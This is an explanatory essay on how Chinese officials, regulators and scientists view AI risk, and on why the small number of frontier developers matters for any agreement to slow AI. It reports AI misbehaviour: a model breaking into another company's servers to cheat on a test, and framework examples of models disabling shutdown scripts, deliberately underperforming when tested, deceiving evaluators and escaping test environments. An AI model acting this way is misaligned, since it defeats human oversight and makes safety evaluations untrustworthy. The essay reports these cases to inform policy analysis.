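# Chinese attitudes toward AI safety and the concentration of AI development among few developers

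## What has to be judged: Chinese views of AI risk and the number of leading developers

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so few organisations do it, and most of them are companies in the United States or China. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, treats these as the two countries that build the world's most advanced systems. Anyone who wants to govern frontier AI therefore needs to know how many developers are building it and what Chinese officials, scientists, company heads and citizens think about its dangers. Researchers mostly study these questions separately, but both matter to a dispute over whether governments and companies could agree to slow frontier AI or make it safer.

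In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies began signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world slow the automation of AI research if necessary, but they did not promise to slow down themselves. In the text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that competition pressures each company and each country not to slow down alone.

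Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as does the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows while its rivals carry on loses ground and hardly lowers the risk, because a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. If its rivals slow, it gains ground by carrying on. Each company therefore carries on whatever it expects of the others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. The usual way out is a deal whose terms the players can check, which is easier to make and police when there are few players. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* offers one version, in which human auditors would monitor all activity inside the frontier laboratories of both countries. This would be feasible for a handful of laboratories if enough auditors could be found,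 but unrealistic for two hundred.

The common reply is that China would not hold back. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) summarizes the reasoning he hears, which is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a shorter version of this argument in September 2026, saying that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

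The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. The second premise depends partly on how much the winner of the race would gain. Sheehan told Thompson that he thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that the first country past some threshold would win a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist it. If he is right, a country could slow somewhat on its own and survive the consequences. The third premise, that China won't slow down, is a factual claim about particular people and institutions, and Thompson reports that many people who rely on it begin by admitting they aren't experts on China.

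Apart from strategy, two factual questions remain. The first is who would have to agree. This depends on which organisations can reach the dangerous level of capability, and their number depends on which level one has in mind. Market share is the wrong measure. Leicht and Singer point out that almost as much risk remains if a single major developer defects, so a pact among companies with 95 percent of the revenue could be worthless if one laboratory in the remaining 5 percent can train a frontier model. The second question is what the various Chinese parties want, and a regulator in Beijing and a start-up founder in Hangzhou may want different things.

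### The basic terms

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself rather than building products on another organisation's models. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Analysts often convert it into equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so that they can add up different kinds of chips. Compute is especially important in debates about agreements because chips are physical objects that outsiders can sometimes count. A government can also block their sale, as the United States does with its export controls on China.

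A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, compares the first to publishing a recipe and the second to serving the dish in a restaurant. The comparison slightly overstates how open open-weight models are, since most developers withhold the training data. The public gets a finished model it can modify rather than full instructions for making one. Open release matters for an agreement mainly because nobody can recall published weights. Developers can promise to hold back their next model, but copies of the last one are already on other people's machines, and users can train the safeguards out of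 them. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so this affects them more than their American rivals.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be minor and threaten nobody's survival. Hajdari recounts one such case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It includes dangers that involve no loss of control, such as terrorists using an obedient model to design a weapon. Chinese experts also use the term in this wide sense. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that a government-backed framework of 2025 had brought "existential risks" into policy, and gave both weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable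 AI as examples, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English distinguishes safety, the absence of accidents and malfunctions, from security, protection against attackers. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that resists shutdown, a hacker who steals a model, or a chatbot that contradicts the government's position on Taiwan.

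A national standard that took effect in November 2025 shows how this complicates translation. Its Chinese drafters gave the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) an English title that refers to "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" because, they explained in a note, the standard deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

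"Security" and "safety" are both defensible choices, but either can mislead. "Security" suggests hackers, who come up in only a few clauses. "Safety", next to "AI", makes a Western specialist think of runaway systems, which are not among the 31 risks listed in the appendix. The first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services. To test a model, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of them. A company could get a perfect score without checking whether its model deceives its operators.

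Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, and some Western analysts took it as a sign that Chinese and American developers had come to agree on catastrophic risks. China Media Project (2025) objected that 10 of the 17 had also helped write the standard, and inferred that the signers probably meant primarily political control of content. The overlap is real, but it doesn't establish that, because a company can screen its chatbot for political content to comply with the law and also worry about dangerous capabilities.

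The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and someone who has just read the standard might take that to mean more censorship. But Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found the clause listed among threats to public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while the content of generative AI is mentioned in another section. That placement makes "safety" the better translation here and large-scale accidents the likelier meaning. Readers can often settle such cases from the surrounding text, but not from a dictionary.

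### Who is who in China

No single Chinese body is in charge of frontier AI risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces a gap between expertise and authority: the institutes that know how to test models cannot give orders, and the ministries that can give orders have few people able to test a model. (The same analysis finds a similar gap in Washington.)

| Body | Role |
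|---|---|
| Party leadership | The Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, which has the final word; one member, Cai Qi, oversees the internet regulator, and another, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The main regulator of the internet, data and AI; developers must file public chatbots with it before launch |
| TC260 | The standards committee under the CAC, which issues the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework |
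| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | The intelligence and state-security service |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The economic planner, with a large say over data centres and data policy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding; its vice ministers have represented China at AI summits abroad |
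| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's voice in international talks, without power over the other ministries |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A state think tank with expertise in testing and standards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes since February 2025; a network of existing institutes that does no testing of its own |
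| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state-affiliated laboratory and one of the most productive Chinese publishers of technical safety research |
| Concordia AI | An organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* |

The bodies that foreigners hear from most are near the bottom of the table or, like the foreign ministry, have little power at home, so their statements should be treated with care. The scientists still should not be ignored, because senior academics sit on the government's advisory bodies. Sheehan judges that these academics often have more say over policy than their American peers, while Chinese executives have less than American executives.

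Six companies come up most often as developers. DeepSeek is a start-up whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he is set on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches human experts in every field, according to a leaked transcript cited by Thompson. Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, has declared the same goal. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The other three are large internet groups with many businesses besides AI. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance developed TikTok.

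### Belief, policy, conduct and willingness to agree

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and has lectured the Politburo on AI. Sheehan reports that in 2021 Gao and his co-authors warned that if an AGI began to improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. On December 2, 2026, Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI over "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*).

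Gao's two statements do not contradict each other. The first is a belief about a system that does not yet exist and that Gao, in 2024, still thought distant, while the second is an opinion about what the state should do now. So the difference between them does not imply that he changed his mind or that one of them was for show.

People who ask what "China thinks" about AI risk tend to conflate four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Stated belief is what someone says about the risks. Policy is what the state requires or funds. Conduct is what companies do when they train, test and release models. Willingness to agree is whether the Chinese side would accept limits that foreigners help set or check, and on what terms.

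Chinese officials may believe that AI is dangerous without being willing to slow its development. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI in September 2026, while his government rejected American calls for a slowdown. One of the six risks was a threat to the political regime, so the minister's concerns only partly overlap with those of a safety researcher in California. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but this does not necessarily show that its officials believed in those risks. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. Sheehan concluded that the wish to stay included could explain the signature on its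 own.

Chinese laboratories could take the danger of AI seriously and still spend little on reducing it. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks they see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow whatever American companies learn about keeping models under control. China could also tighten its rules on frontier models while refusing every treaty. Sheehan doubts that the United States and China can currently reach binding, enforceable agreements, but he expects that each could reduce risks at home for the sake of its own security.

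Willingness is the hardest of the four to observe, because people reveal it only in response to an offer, and the offers so far have been tied to other proposals. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed pacing frontier development. He had also asked for tighter chip controls against China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that the official attacks focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talk about China, and that the wider Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical but did not reject the idea outright. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will refuse a slowdown combined with containment, but poor evidence of how it would respond to any other kind.

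There is also little reason to think the answer is fixed. In the same month, Eric Xu of the technology company Huawei argued that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should build faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Taken at face value, his claim is about the current level of Chinese models, which are improving. Leicht and Singer think the official position may well change as Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

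## Reading Chinese government documents on AI risk

Chinese officials have written a great deal about AI risk and often publish an English translation alongside, so foreigners can easily quote them. It is harder to judge how much authority a statement has, which depends on its source. A warning that AI might escape human control imposes duties if it is in a regulation, and signals a priority if it comes from Xi Jinping. In an institute's annual report, it may be the opinion of a few researchers. Foreign commentators often quote all of these as the view of "Beijing".

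A reader can assess most Chinese government documents on AI risk by asking who issued the text, whether it is binding, which risks it names and in what order, and what officials did afterwards. The title page usually names the issuer. The order of the risks fairly indicates the issuing body's priorities, though it may only reflect that body's job. What officials did afterwards takes longest to establish but is the best evidence, because officials who turn a text into tests or fines evidently took it seriously.

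| Level | Who issues it | Whether it binds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party decisions | Xi Jinping; the Party's Central Committee | Directs officials, who then write the rules for companies | Third Plenum decision (July 2024); Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
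| National plans | State Council | Sets goals for ministries and local governments | AI development plan (2017) |
| Departmental rules | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Yes, with penalties | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Guidelines and ethical norms | Ministries and their expert committees | Usually no penalties of their own | Ethical norms (2021); guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) |
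| National standards | Standardization Administration of China, with TC260 as drafter | A few are mandatory; regulators also test against voluntary ones | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) |
| Frameworks and practice guides | TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT and other institutes | No | Annual reports on AI safety |

This ranking is by political authority, which differs from legal force. In practice a Party decision outranks any law, but no company can violate one directly, because the Party uses it to tell officials what to regulate and leaves the details to them. The documents near the top also tend to be vague, so anyone who wants to know what Chinese specialists think could go wrong with a model has to read the frameworks near the bottom.

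Texts without legal force can still change what companies do. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the latest framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark they may follow when they oversee products. Companies also help write such texts, so they can hardly claim to be surprised when inspectors use them. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, two large state banks and a technical centre of the CAC helped write TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI applications. But foreign databases can make such documents look more binding than they are. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in an American collection of AI laws and policies, marks the first framework as "enacted", which a hurried reader would take to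 mean that it is law.

### An old phrase about human control

The idea of keeping AI under human control appears at nearly every level of the ladder, so it is a good test of the method. The State Council's 2017 plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI as a condition on a much larger ambition, which was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The stronger wording dates from September 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms for AI. The committee wanted to ensure that AI is "always under human control", by which it meant that people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and halt a system at any time. These are mostly a user's rights against a product, and nothing in the passage concerns a machine that resists being halted.

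Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a non-binding diplomatic text seeking other governments' support for Chinese principles, contains the same phrase. The phrase was already two years old by then and predates ChatGPT, so a Chinese leader's use of it today is, on its own, poor evidence of alarm about recent models. A reader also has to look at the context.

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 matters more within China, because a Central Committee decision sets the agenda for ministries. It calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan* as a matter of public safety. An analyst told China Media Project soon afterwards that this was the first time such a high-level policy document had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content. The analyst added that the form of the system was still open to debate. Sheehan also saw safety becoming a higher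 priority for Beijing at the time, though he found the concern still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The idea became technical in TC260's framework. The framework has included loss of control since version 1.0, of September 2024, though some reports in September 2026 credited version 3.0 with adding it. That first version covers the possibility that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes the passage. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control among the risks in 1.0.

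The confusion is understandable, because the scenario gets only about a sentence in 1.0, at the end of a long list of risks. It is the last item under ethical risks, and the drafters presented it as a possibility they could not rule out. Commentators also disagree about how to classify the risks in 1.0, though the scenario is in that version either way. Wen says the class of "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society, first appeared in version 2.0, while Geopolitechs already finds it in 1.0.

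Version 2.0, published in September 2025, now describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before the AI gathers resources and seeks power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Reuters, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned AI "breaking loose". For extreme situations, Version 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control". Sheehan and Singer point out that human control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI.

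Many of the changes in 2.0 concern issues other than AI escaping human control. Version 2.0 discusses the danger that terrorists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and suggests keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. It also covers the misuse of open-weight models and a fall in demand for human labour, and introduces a method for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. Geopolitechs compares 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages from research to everyday use.

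Some of the proposals were thin. For flaws that spread from open-weight models to the products built on them, the drafters recommended only a more thorough assessment of the problem, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, the idea moved both down and up the ladder. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only answering questions. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in this sense, which is a far smaller problem than extinction and one that officials can act on now.

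Xi discussed AI risk in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and, according to Reuters, that the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. The phrase about control was old, but "intrinsic" and "derivative" are also the names of risk classes in TC260's framework. These specialist terms had probably reached China's top leadership, which suggests that somebody near Xi takes the framework's analysis seriously, though it doesn't show that Xi ranks those risks highly. The speech was also hopeful about AI. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) quotes him describing it as "a mighty force" for human well-being.

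At the conference, the economic planning ministry and other departments followed up with an action plan for international cooperation that had a similar emphasis. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from the state research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, lists the plan's eight headings in order, with data, computing power and open-source software first and cooperation on safety seventh. That order fits a plan meant to attract developing countries, which want access to AI more than protection from it, so it is weaker evidence of China's priorities at home.

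Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance, with drafters from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, other research institutes and companies. The largest change concerns agents and robots. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate sections on both and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

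The new version also treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a defect of existing models. Under "behaviour deviating from expectations", it says that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed text gives cases from industry reports. Some models disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of their test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI model's intrusion at Hugging Face in July. The document concludes that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable.

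The preface goes further. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control needs "attention and vigilance". Western safety researchers have the same concerns, but a reader who knew only the content rules for chatbots would not expect to find them in a document that China's internet regulator supervised.

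In the general principles on the next page, the drafters call the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, promise to "actively study" common rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. Studying rules is a modest commitment, and the sentence sets no capability threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

The framework's intended audience also matters, because if it were mainly diplomacy, its warnings would show what Chinese officials want foreigners to hear. Version 2.0 has an official English translation and refers to Xi's Initiative, but Sheehan and Singer concluded that its main audience was domestic. The CAC had released it at its annual Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly was about to meet, and version 1.0 had already led to work on Chinese standards. Version 3.0 appeared at the same domestic event, again in both languages. Diplomacy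 is part of its purpose, since the drafters recommend the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation as a platform for international rules, but it also includes nine pages on agent permissions, which are of little use to foreign ministries.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released version 3.0, the CAC's magazine published an essay on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. A minister outranks a standards committee, and Chen's ministry has powers of arrest. But an essay creates no rules, and Chen was writing as the head of an intelligence service. The financial news site 金融界, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives the six risks in this order:

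1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheap to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign services gather data with AI, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products.
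4. Technological monopoly, by which Chen means mainly foreign controls on exports.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. Warfare. Algorithms increasingly decide who sees and strikes first.

Loss of control is not one of the headings. The nearest is the fifth, which is about not knowing whom to blame for a machine's decision. In most of the others, the danger is an enemy using AI. The first risk is the one Chen ties to the spread of the technology: by June 2026, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products, and models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day.

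Chen's remedies fit this diagnosis. He wants a platform to monitor AI security and give early warning, stronger security reviews, research on chips and basic software, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He still supports AI development. The essay calls innovation the primary driving force and security "the baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

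The two official lists, published a day apart under the CAC's auspices, have different priorities because different people wrote them. An intelligence minister would start with subversion and foreign spies whatever his colleagues believed about runaway AI. Framework 3.0 starts with hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, as engineers would. The minister's list therefore doesn't show that political security is Beijing's real concern or that the framework is insincere.

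Other texts disagree more directly. One Chinese think-tank report of late 2025 reportedly ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. This is weak evidence against a strong version of the view that Beijing is alarmed. Think-tank reports are among the least authoritative documents, this one predates the incidents of 2026, and specialists can rank a risk low because it seems distant rather than because they think it would be harmless. The tone is common among industry-minded institutes. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), for example, presents safety as a core that has to be built into the "flywheel" of development if the industry is to grow well.

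In mid-November 2026, however, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is hard to place in the table. Party officials read it for guidance, but some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article also did not call for slowing down. If its wording appears in a Party decision or a speech by Xi, there will be much stronger evidence that policy has changed.

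### Fear of catastrophe or control of information

One reading of this record is that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously and is working out how to respond. A competing reading is that Beijing is mainly concerned with the Party's control of information, and that the language of AI safety makes that concern sound respectable. China Media Project leans towards the second reading and argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

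*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) begins with an apparent paradox from September 2026. President Trump sided with Beijing against restraint, yet after Xi's visit the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. In Washington, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control, and neither government agreed to slow anything down. The paradox goes away if the American argument is about speed and the Chinese one is about control. An official can want the state to be able to inspect, steer and switch off every AI system, and also want Chinese companies to build those systems as fast as they can.

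This helps to explain the calm tone of the official texts. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines the response to a rogue AI as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and hauling in those responsible. That might work against a chatbot in a Chinese data centre, but it would work badly against a model whose weights are already on computers around the world, or one that had copied itself abroad. TC260's examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts, so at least some of the government's advisers know that shutting a model down isn't a complete solution.

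The information-control reading explains a good deal. Sheehan and Singer, who take the framework seriously, write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The standards process follows the same pattern. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 the government had put some of them into effect. Those that Sheehan and Singer mention deal with labelling AI-generated content, which helps against fraud as well as political rumours but doesn't address the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

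But censorship alone does not explain the passages on self-replication, chemical weapons or models that deliberately underperform when tested. The drafters have kept these passages through successive versions and made them more specific each time. Binding rules have also spread beyond political speech. Interim measures for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in mid-July 2026.

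The two concerns also overlap. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A system that nobody could switch off would threaten the Party whatever it said about Taiwan, and an official might want to prevent such a system for that reason alone. For someone negotiating limits on these systems, the official's motive would matter less than whether the official could be held to those limits.

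The lack of public disagreement in China does not establish that people agree with the government about AI risk. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Officials who thought the state was neglecting or exaggerating catastrophic risk would be unlikely to publish a rebuttal. Official documents therefore show which positions are permitted but give little idea of how many people hold them.

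The most plausible conclusion is that China's technical advisers take catastrophic risk seriously and its leaders now mention it, but that it has so far had little effect on binding rules. More warnings would add little evidence that leaders are concerned about the risk. A measure that hinders AI development and is useless for censorship would be better evidence. Chan (2026) reasons similarly about climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled—and what that means for AI*, arguing that Chinese leaders would not be trying so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, if they cared only about energy security. A comparable step in AI would be to delay the release of a popular model because it had helped testers design a pathogen or had tried to evade shutdown.

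Enforcement is the place to look for such steps. A CAC fine for a company that skipped tests of dangerous capabilities would count for more than another version of the framework. Regulators are not yet well placed to impose such fines. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said at the launch of version 3.0 that China still lacked routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Until that system works, it will be hard to hold a developer to its claim that its model passed.

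The courts have also begun to address liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, analyses an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to that of users, and the standard is stricter for robots. This gives companies a reason to control their agents, but liability takes effect after the harm, through a lawsuit, and is a poor deterrent for accidents too large for the company to pay for.

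The planned AI law would be the clearest test of the information-control reading. The government announced in 2023 that it would draft one, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised the UN on AI. Both contain provisions relevant to frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the legislature adopts such requirements, with mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and the power to block a release, that reading will be hard to maintain, whereas a law that only consolidated the existing content rules would support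 it. Both drafts exempt open-source AI, and since China's leading developers publish many of their best models, a broad exemption could leave the most capable systems free of the requirements meant for them.

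## Finding out what Chinese AI researchers think

Chinese leaders rely on scientists to explain frontier AI to them, and some of those scientists have warned for years that people could lose control of it. Their speeches and the statements they have signed show what a few prominent people argue. A survey of a representative sample could show how many of their colleagues agree. Research papers show what scientists work on, but they may choose their topics for reasons other than worry about AI.

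### What prominent scientists have argued

Public statements in China need careful reading. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of these scientists, notes that prudent people don't contradict Party guidelines in public, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable room to speak their minds where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that scientists' warnings about AI are a show for foreigners, since most are in Chinese, many come from events with only Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Vanity is a likelier distortion, as some scientists may talk about AI safety to join a supposed global class of far-sighted technologists. The essay considers this most likely where their interest is recent and shallow.

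Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, wrote as early as 2015 that machines could match or surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of AGI. They attributed these risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness", by which they seem to have meant something like an AI that understands its situation and schemes to evade control. Two years later he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that if a spear is too sharp, one should build stronger shields and leave the spear alone.

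Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research at Tsinghua University, worries because today's neural networks are fragile and nobody can fully explain or control them. For this reason, he said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He dismissed the idea then that people would use AI to create weapons, and pointed instead to fraud with deepfakes. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that combines neural networks with the explicit knowledge of older systems, although he thinks that no intelligent machine can be completely obedient. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

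Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. The law is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. Zhou now has some influence over how the state applies such ideas. He chairs TC260's new AI safety group, and at its first meeting in March 2026 he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

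Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is more concerned about speed. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2025, he said that once AI directs its own training, it will develop faster and could exceed what humans can forecast and control. He added that rushed deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats the speech as notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. However, the warning took up one slide, and Zheng may not have given the Politburo the same warning.

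Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, expects large models to deceive people once the models are intelligent enough. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons could take decades. Both warnings appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that opposes building superintelligence. MIRI deliberately chose encouraging examples, so the collection is a good source of quotations but can't show how common such views are.

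MIRI notes that Zeng has also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and a call to pause giant AI experiments. In March 2026 he chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts who were preparing a report on frontier risks for the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led forum. Xue Lan, a policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua, attended as an adviser. Xue has taken part in the debate by helping to build institutions and signing joint statements.

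The differences between these scientists would matter in a negotiation. Better engineering could remove part of Zhang's worry. Zhou's rule allows any speed of development as long as safety keeps up, and Huang now wants more defence without slowing development. Zheng's point about temporary advantages is a more direct argument for an agreement between countries, since a country that holds back alone gives its rivals that advantage. Someone who counted all seven as "worried about AI" would learn little about how many would support a slowdown.

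### A joint statement and a new association

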